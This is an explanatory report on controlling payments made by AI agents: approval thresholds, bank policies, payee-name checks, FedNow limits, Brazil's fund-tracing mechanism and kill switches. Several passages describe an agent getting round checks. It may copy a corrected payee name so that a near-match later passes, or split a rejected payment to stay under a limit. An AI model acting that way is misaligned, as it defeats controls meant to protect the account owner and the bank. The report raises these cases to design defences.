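The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February come closer to the liquidity warning. At that meeting of industry and academic experts, some members asked whether a kill switch that shut off one system could also impede payments across the financial system. But their question was about an emergency stop rather than a routine wait for an approver, and according to the minutes, members' views aren't those of the Bank. The liquidity warning is therefore best treated as Davidovic and Tourpe's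 own argument.

The direct cost of delay is small. At 4% interest, delaying a £5 million transfer by six minutes costs about £2.30. The serious costs arise when other payments depend on that money and fail, or when many banks wait for one another.

The break-even formula also gives a reason not to delay many of these transfers. If an agent sends £5 million to the wrong account but the bank owns that account too, the bank can move the money back. If it recovers 99.9% of the value on average, prior approval saves about £6 per transfer. A transfer to another institution is much riskier, so a bank could let its agent move money between the bank's own accounts without approval and have an employee approve payments to anyone else.

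Agents may be reasonably good at this kind of work. Davidovic and Tourpe cite research by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. In that research, generative AI systems without specialised training kept precautionary reserves, put urgent payments first and balanced liquidity costs against settlement delays.

Bank staff may also struggle to keep up. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that at the consortium's next meeting, in June, members observed that human approval may not be practical in all contexts. They suggested greater use of wargaming, in which firms rehearse how their systems would respond to unexpected events.

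### How banks and payment firms set the trade-off

Large American banks have mostly chosen a stricter rule for customers' outside AI agents than requiring approval only above a break-even amount. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that four of the biggest banks turn away agents that use a customer's login, and that outside agents may view accounts but can't move money on their own.

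According to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*, Morgan Stanley has blocked outside agents from its platforms. Citi doesn't let them log in or make transactions on its digital banking platforms, but allows limited read-only access through certain approved providers. Citi has these restrictions even though it promotes instant payments as well suited to purchases by agents.

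Bank of America's position comes closest to requiring human approval before every transfer. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said in October that the bank was working with AI providers to ensure that a human authorises money leaving an account. The bank is also developing rules on who would be liable for payments that AI authorises.

Requiring a person to approve every payment sets the threshold at zero. That would be nearly right if outside agents were very unreliable. If 5% of their payments were wrong and 20% of the money was recovered, approval would be worthwhile above about £42. At an error rate of 0.02%, requiring approval for every payment would delay thousands of payments for little benefit. The banks don't appear to have published error rates that would show which case is closer to reality. IBTimes UK notes that the reports don't establish widespread unauthorised transfers or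 customer losses.

The banks' incentives also differ from their customers'. The customer bears most of the harm from a delayed payment, while the bank may have to refund an unauthorised one. Delay can even help the bank. Danny Lohrfink, co-founder of Wealth.com, points out in The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access* that banks profit when friction keeps customers' money in cash, which the banks can lend at higher rates. But he thinks a person should always be involved in wire transfers, because these have "no undo button".

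For now, these restrictions probably don't inconvenience customers much. Breeden said in June that consumers and merchants had mainly used agents for recommendations, and that people still carried out the transactions. Many people seem to prefer this. In PYMNTS's own research, cited in its *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026), half of Americans said they had made a retail purchase with AI's help, but only 24% were willing to let an agent both shop and pay.

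Other parts of the industry favour approving some payments and delegating the rest to the agent. The Payments Association, a trade body, describes one model in which the customer confirms the payment and another in which the agent pays within rules on amount, category or geography. A bank could offer both and use the break-even amount to decide which applies.

Companies that sell payment technology describe a similar division, though they have an interest in persuading banks to automate. In interviews for PYMNTS's *Four Payments Executives Define Where Automation Still Needs Human Approval*, executives from Paymentology, Tungsten Automation, Maverick Payments and i2c say that payment size, unfamiliar activity and conflicting information help determine when a person steps in. These factors roughly match the formula, since size is A, and an unfamiliar payee or contradictory records suggest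 a higher p. In PYMNTS's *i2c* (2026), Matt Pearce of i2c predicts that people will keep reviewing high-stakes exceptions for another three to five years.

None of these banks or vendors seems to have published the sum above which it asks for approval, or how long its approvals take.

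## What can protect a payment that no person approves?

Banks and payers can protect a payment without asking anyone to approve it. Their software can compare the payee's name with the name on the account, refuse payments above a limit, or send a doubtful payment through a slower payment system. Most of these protections add no more than a few seconds, but each misses errors that a well-informed person might catch. Once the money has gone, the bank can only try to trace it and shut off the agent before it sends more.

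### Checking the payee's name

The UK's Confirmation of Payee and the EU's Verification of Payee work in much the same way. The payer's bank sends the payee's name and account number to the payee's bank, which compares the name with the one on the account. The payee's bank replies that the names match, nearly match or don't match, or that it can't check them. The payer sees the result before confirming the payment. The exchange usually takes a second or two, and in the EU it happens before the ten seconds allowed for the transfer begin.

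If the names nearly match, the reply includes the account holder's real name. A person can use this to decide whether "Harbour Timber" and "Harbour Timber Supplies Ltd" are the same company. To finish its task, an agent may just copy the corrected name and try again. The second check then produces a full match because the first one supplied the name, and the payment will look normal in the bank's records.

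The bank can prevent this by keeping the first result and stopping the payment if the name is only a near match. Its software could ignore trivial differences, such as "Ltd" and "Limited", and leave the others for a person to check. Some correct payments will then wait until morning, because many genuine businesses trade under a name that isn't on their bank account.

A name check works best against a misread digit or a forged invoice that pairs the real supplier's name with a stranger's account. It doesn't help when the name matches the account but the payee is wrong. An agent might confuse two real suppliers, or a fraudster might open an account as "Meridian Receivables Ltd" and write that the supplier now collects its money through that company. If the agent takes both the name and the account number from the invoice, the check shows only that they match each other. Taking the name from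 the firm's own supplier records is safer. Name checks also miss duplicate payments and wrong amounts.

The evidence on name checks is encouraging but hard to interpret. SurePay, which sells the Dutch version, has claimed that the check cut fraud by 81% and misdirected payments by 67%. The largest UK banks introduced the check in 2020. According to UK Finance, losses to invoice scams fell from about £114 million in 2019 to about £57 million in 2021, but losses to all scams in which customers authorised the payment rose from £456 million to £583 million over the same period. The pandemic changed how people shopped and how criminals worked, so the check alone can't explain either change. These figures also reflect how people responded to the check's results, and an agent might respond quite differently.

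American payers can't yet count on a name check for FedNow payments. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) was still exploring how to make its payee name verification easier to use in real time. That month it launched a different tool, network intelligence, for early adopters. Before sending a payment, a bank's software can request data FedNow has observed about the receiving account. The bank can then send the payment, hold it or pass it to a reviewer.

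The details of this tool are confidential, but it could plausibly detect an account that has suddenly started receiving large sums. It will probably reveal much less about a new account, which has no history, whether it belongs to a fraudster or a new supplier.

### FedNow's lists and limits

Each bank on FedNow can keep a negative list of accounts at other banks. FedNow rejects a payment order that names one of these accounts. According to the Federal Reserve's procedures, the bank and account numbers must match an entry exactly, apart from spaces, dashes and slashes. New entries take effect almost immediately.

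A negative list can stop an agent from paying a known fraudster a second time. It is much weaker against the first payment, because banks don't share their lists over FedNow. An account already used to defraud customers of nine other banks may not be on the list at the building firm's bank.

After a wrong payment, a bank should be careful about how it adds the recipient's account to its block list. It can block payments to the account, payments from it, or both. FedNow also checks returned payments against the list, so a bank that blocks both directions could reject its own customer's refund.

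A second control, called account activity thresholds, limits how much an account can send, or how many payments it can make, within a chosen period. *News Update* (Kazmi, 2025), a post for the payment software company Alacriti, gives the default limits as $1 million in 24 hours for consumers and $10 million for businesses and government bodies. Under the business limit, the building firm's agent could pay the same $9,400 invoice 1,063 times in a day.

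Banks can choose much tighter limits. The Federal Reserve suggests, for example, a lower threshold for new account holders than for business customers. A limit on the number of payments is especially useful against software that repeats a mistake. If an agent is about to overpay 300 contractors by $80 each, a limit of 50 payments a day reduces the overpayment from $24,000 to $4,000. The other 250 contractors receive nothing until someone corrects the pay rate, because FedNow rejects the whole payment instead of reducing it.

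FedNow also limits the size of each payment. The default for customer payments is $100,000, but a bank can choose any whole-dollar limit from $1 to the network's maximum. The limit applies to every customer payment the bank sends under the same routing number, the number that identifies an American bank, so a bank can't set it at $5,000 for agents without also restricting other customers using that number. The bank could send agents' payments under a separate routing number or, more simply, enforce a lower limit for agents in its own software.

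An agent whose $9,400 payment is rejected might try two payments of $4,700 instead, so the bank needs a daily limit on the total sent across all payment rails.

FedNow's checks against negative lists and activity thresholds have to fit within the 20 seconds allowed for a payment. If a check takes too long, FedNow skips it and continues processing the payment. The skipped check appears in a detailed daily report, which is off by default, or in the results of a manual query. A bank that relies on these controls for agents' payments should therefore run its own versions of the checks before submitting a payment, and make sure that its agents can't change the settings.

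### Sending the payment another way

A bank or firm can also send doubtful and non-urgent payments over a slower rail. If the building firm's software sends any payment to a new account by ACH, the bookkeeper has until Monday's batch to cancel the agent's Friday evening order. If he doesn't find the error until Wednesday, the firm can still attempt a reversal.

This gives him a chance to catch almost any kind of error, including a duplicate or an extra zero. But the payment goes out if he does nothing, so the slower rail helps only if he spots the error in his Monday morning check.

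The supplier pays for some of this protection. If it borrows at 8%, waiting three days for $9,400 costs it about $6, but the delay could do much more harm to a supplier that needs the money for Friday's wages. The supplier also loses the certainty of an instant payment, so a cautious one might hold back the goods until the period for an ACH reversal has passed.

Cards give the payer more protection, because she can usually dispute a charge if the goods never arrive. But the supplier would lose $235 of its $9,400 to a 2.5% card fee, so it may refuse the card or raise its price.

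The firm shouldn't let the agent decide which payments are doubtful. A forged invoice will often describe the payment as urgent, and if the agent treats that claim as true, it will choose the fastest rail. A fixed rule, such as using ACH for any account the firm hasn't paid before, is harder for a forger to get around.

FedNow's request for payment, in which the payee's bank asks for the money, offers some protection without a slower payment system. The payee's bank promises that the request has a legitimate purpose. For a business, that means a current sale or a sum that the payer owes or has already agreed to pay. If the promise was false, the payer's bank can seek the money back within 95 days of settlement, instead of the usual 60 days for a return request.

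The promise gives the payee's bank a reason to watch its customers. The Federal Reserve requires that bank to monitor how many requests its customers send and to investigate unusual activity. But the Reserve Banks don't decide whether a request was legitimate, so the two banks may have to resolve a dispute elsewhere. Delivering poor-quality goods doesn't normally break the promise.

### How Brazil traces stolen money

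Brazil's instant payment system, Pix, is one source of evidence. It had 148 million individual users in December 2025, or about 86% of adults, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório de Gestão do Pix* (2026).

Pix has two main protections for money that has already left the payer's bank. The first, available since 2021, is a precautionary block, which lets the payee's bank freeze a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours before the payee can use the money. The payer can't rely on this block, or on a receiving bank's hold on FedNow, because the payee's bank has to notice the problem.

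The second is the Special Return Mechanism (MED, its Portuguese initials), which handles payments that customers dispute after the money arrives. Banco Central do Brasil's *Aprimoramentos no Mecanismo Especial de Devolução* (2025) puts the average recovery in 2025 at only 9.3% of the disputed value. The original mechanism could freeze and return money only from the first account that received it, and fraudsters quickly spread the money among other accounts.

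A new version, MED 2.0, follows the money further:

1. The victim reports the fraud, and her bank opens a recovery case.
2. The central Pix directory traces later transfers and selects those most likely to have carried the stolen money.
3. The banks that received those transfers freeze what they can, then have up to seven days to accept or reject the fraud report.
4. If the accepted reports form an unbroken path from the first account, the victim's bank has 72 hours to start the returns.
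5. The directory sends the return requests one after another until it has recovered the full amount or has no more accounts to try.

In the central bank's worked example, a fraudster steals 1,000 reais and empties the first account. The directory recovers 200 reais from one account, 50 from another and 750 from a third, so the victim gets everything back. The old mechanism would have recovered nothing. The example only illustrates the design, and real fraudsters may withdraw cash or use more accounts than the directory can follow.

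The new rules took effect on 2 February 2026, according to Itabira Online, a regional news site. Victims can receive a refund within 11 days of their complaint (Correio Braziliense, 2026).

There don't yet seem to be public figures on how much more money MED 2.0 recovers. Banco Central do Brasil's *Fórum Pix* (2026) still listed MED 2.0 as work in progress in March. Itabira Online cites experts who forecast up to 40% fewer successful scams. The payment company PagBrasil's *Understanding MED 2.0* (2026) warns that recovery is neither automatic nor guaranteed.

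Even a much better recovery rate would do little to undo an agent's ordinary mistakes. The Paypers' *Pix introduces digital dispute feature for fraud cases* notes that customers can't use the dispute function after sending money to the wrong Pix key, the identifier that stands in for an account number. The function also excludes commercial disputes and purchases the customer regrets. So a customer may be able to dispute a payment their agent made on a forged invoice, but probably not one it made because it mixed up two suppliers.

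MED also covers operational failures, so it might apply differently to a bank's own agent. If a bank's repair agent sends the same payment twice, the bank could argue that the duplicate was an operational failure.

### Waiting periods in Singapore and India

Brazil's protections begin after the money reaches the payee's bank. Singapore and India also delay or restrict some payments before they leave the payer.

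In Singapore, a customer who activates her digital security token on a new device must wait 12 hours before taking certain risky actions, such as adding a payee or raising a limit. This rule has been part of the country's framework for sharing scam losses since December 2024. It hinders a thief who takes over an account, but it rarely affects an agent using access the customer set up months ago.

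A newer measure is more relevant to agents. Since October 2025, major retail banks in Singapore have rejected online transfers, or held them for 24 hours, when an account with at least S$50,000 loses more than half its balance within a day. This would not stop a single wrong payment of S$9,400 from an account containing S$60,000. If a faulty agent kept paying the same invoice, the first three payments would go through and the bank would hold or reject the fourth.

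In India, a customer who has just registered for the UPI instant payment system, or moved it to a new phone, can generally send at most 5,000 rupees in the first 24 hours. This limit also protects mainly against stolen access.

Indian officials have considered delaying some payments, which is closer to what an agent's owner needs. In 2023, they discussed a four-hour delay for the first transfer above 2,000 rupees between any two users, and in early 2026 the Reserve Bank of India raised the idea of delaying the credit of some payments. Both were only proposals for discussion. A delay on first payments would apply to a payment on a forged invoice with a new account number, while payments to regular suppliers would remain instant. It would help only if the bank told the payer about the delay and let her cancel.

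No public figures seem to isolate how much the Singaporean or Indian waiting periods have reduced losses.

### Shutting off the agent

A shut-off control, or "kill switch", stops an agent from sending more payments but, like cancelling a mandate, can't undo one that is already final. A person may also be too slow to use the switch. An agent that sends 300 payments in a minute will have finished before its owner unlocks her phone. An automatic limit on the number of payments protects her better against that kind of fault. The switch is mainly useful for keeping the agent off while someone investigates.

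If the owner's switch only closes the agent's program, the bank may still hold scheduled payments and orders that the agent has already placed. The bank needs to cancel the agent's access and stop any payments it hasn't yet submitted. It must also find out what happened to payments that were in progress. Otherwise, a replacement agent may find an invoice with no recorded payment and pay it again.

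Davidovic and Tourpe recommend these switches and note that firms trading in financial markets already use similar controls on automated orders. But those controls depend on regulated firms, central control and clear responsibility. An agent that works across several platforms may have no single operator who can stop it everywhere.

An attacker could misuse a switch, and Davidovic and Tourpe warn that a badly designed one could also become a single point of failure or let one shutdown set off others. If a bank stopped every customer's agent because one had failed, thousands of correct payments could miss their deadlines. They prefer a graduated approach, in which a bank could first block one agent's payments to new accounts, then all of its payments, and stop other agents only if they showed the same fault. They also want clear rules about who may use a switch and a record of each use.

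### One forged invoice

Suppose the building firm has $60,000 in its account and lets its agent pay invoices of up to $10,000 without approval. At seven on Friday evening, the agent receives a forged invoice for $9,400 with the supplier's name and a stranger's account number. Nobody looks at the account until the bookkeeper arrives on Monday morning. The table shows what would happen with each protection on its own, including some that the firm's bank may not offer.

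| Protection | What happens to the forged payment | Delay to a correct payment |
|---|---|---|
| Name check | The names don't match, so it stops if the software treats that result as a refusal | A second or two, or longer after a false alarm |
| FedNow negative list | It goes through unless the firm's bank has already listed the account | None that the payer would notice |
| FedNow network intelligence | The bank may stop it if the account's history looks suspicious | A brief query, plus any review |
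| FedNow's default limits | It goes through, because it is far below them | None |
| A $5,000 daily limit for the agent | It stops | None within the limit; above it, until someone acts |
| ACH for new accounts | It waits until Monday, and the bookkeeper can cancel it | Usually one to four days |
| Singapore's hold on large outflows | It goes through, because it uses only 16% of the balance | None |
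| Brazil's return mechanism | It goes through, and the firm recovers about $874 at the 2025 average rate | None |
| Shutting off the agent at 7:05 | It has already gone, but later payments stop | None until someone uses the switch |

The $5,000 limit stops the payment only because of its size, so it would also stop the genuine $9,400 invoice and let a forged one for $4,900 through. The name check and the slower rail distinguish better between good and bad payments, and they can be used together.

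To see how much each might add, imagine 100 forged invoices of this size, worth $940,000 in total. Seventy use the real supplier's name, and the other 30 use a new name that matches the fraudster's account. The bookkeeper catches 60% of the forgeries that reach him on Monday. These shares are invented, and the figures ignore any money the firm gets back later.

| Protection | Forged invoices paid | Loss |
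|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | $940,000 |
| Name check only | 30 | $282,000 |
| ACH and Monday review only | 40 | $376,000 |
| Both | 12 | $112,800 |

The last row assumes that the bookkeeper catches the 30 renamed invoices at the same rate as the rest. If he only checks that the name matches the account, he will repeat the software's test and miss all 30. He would do better to phone the supplier on a number the firm already had.
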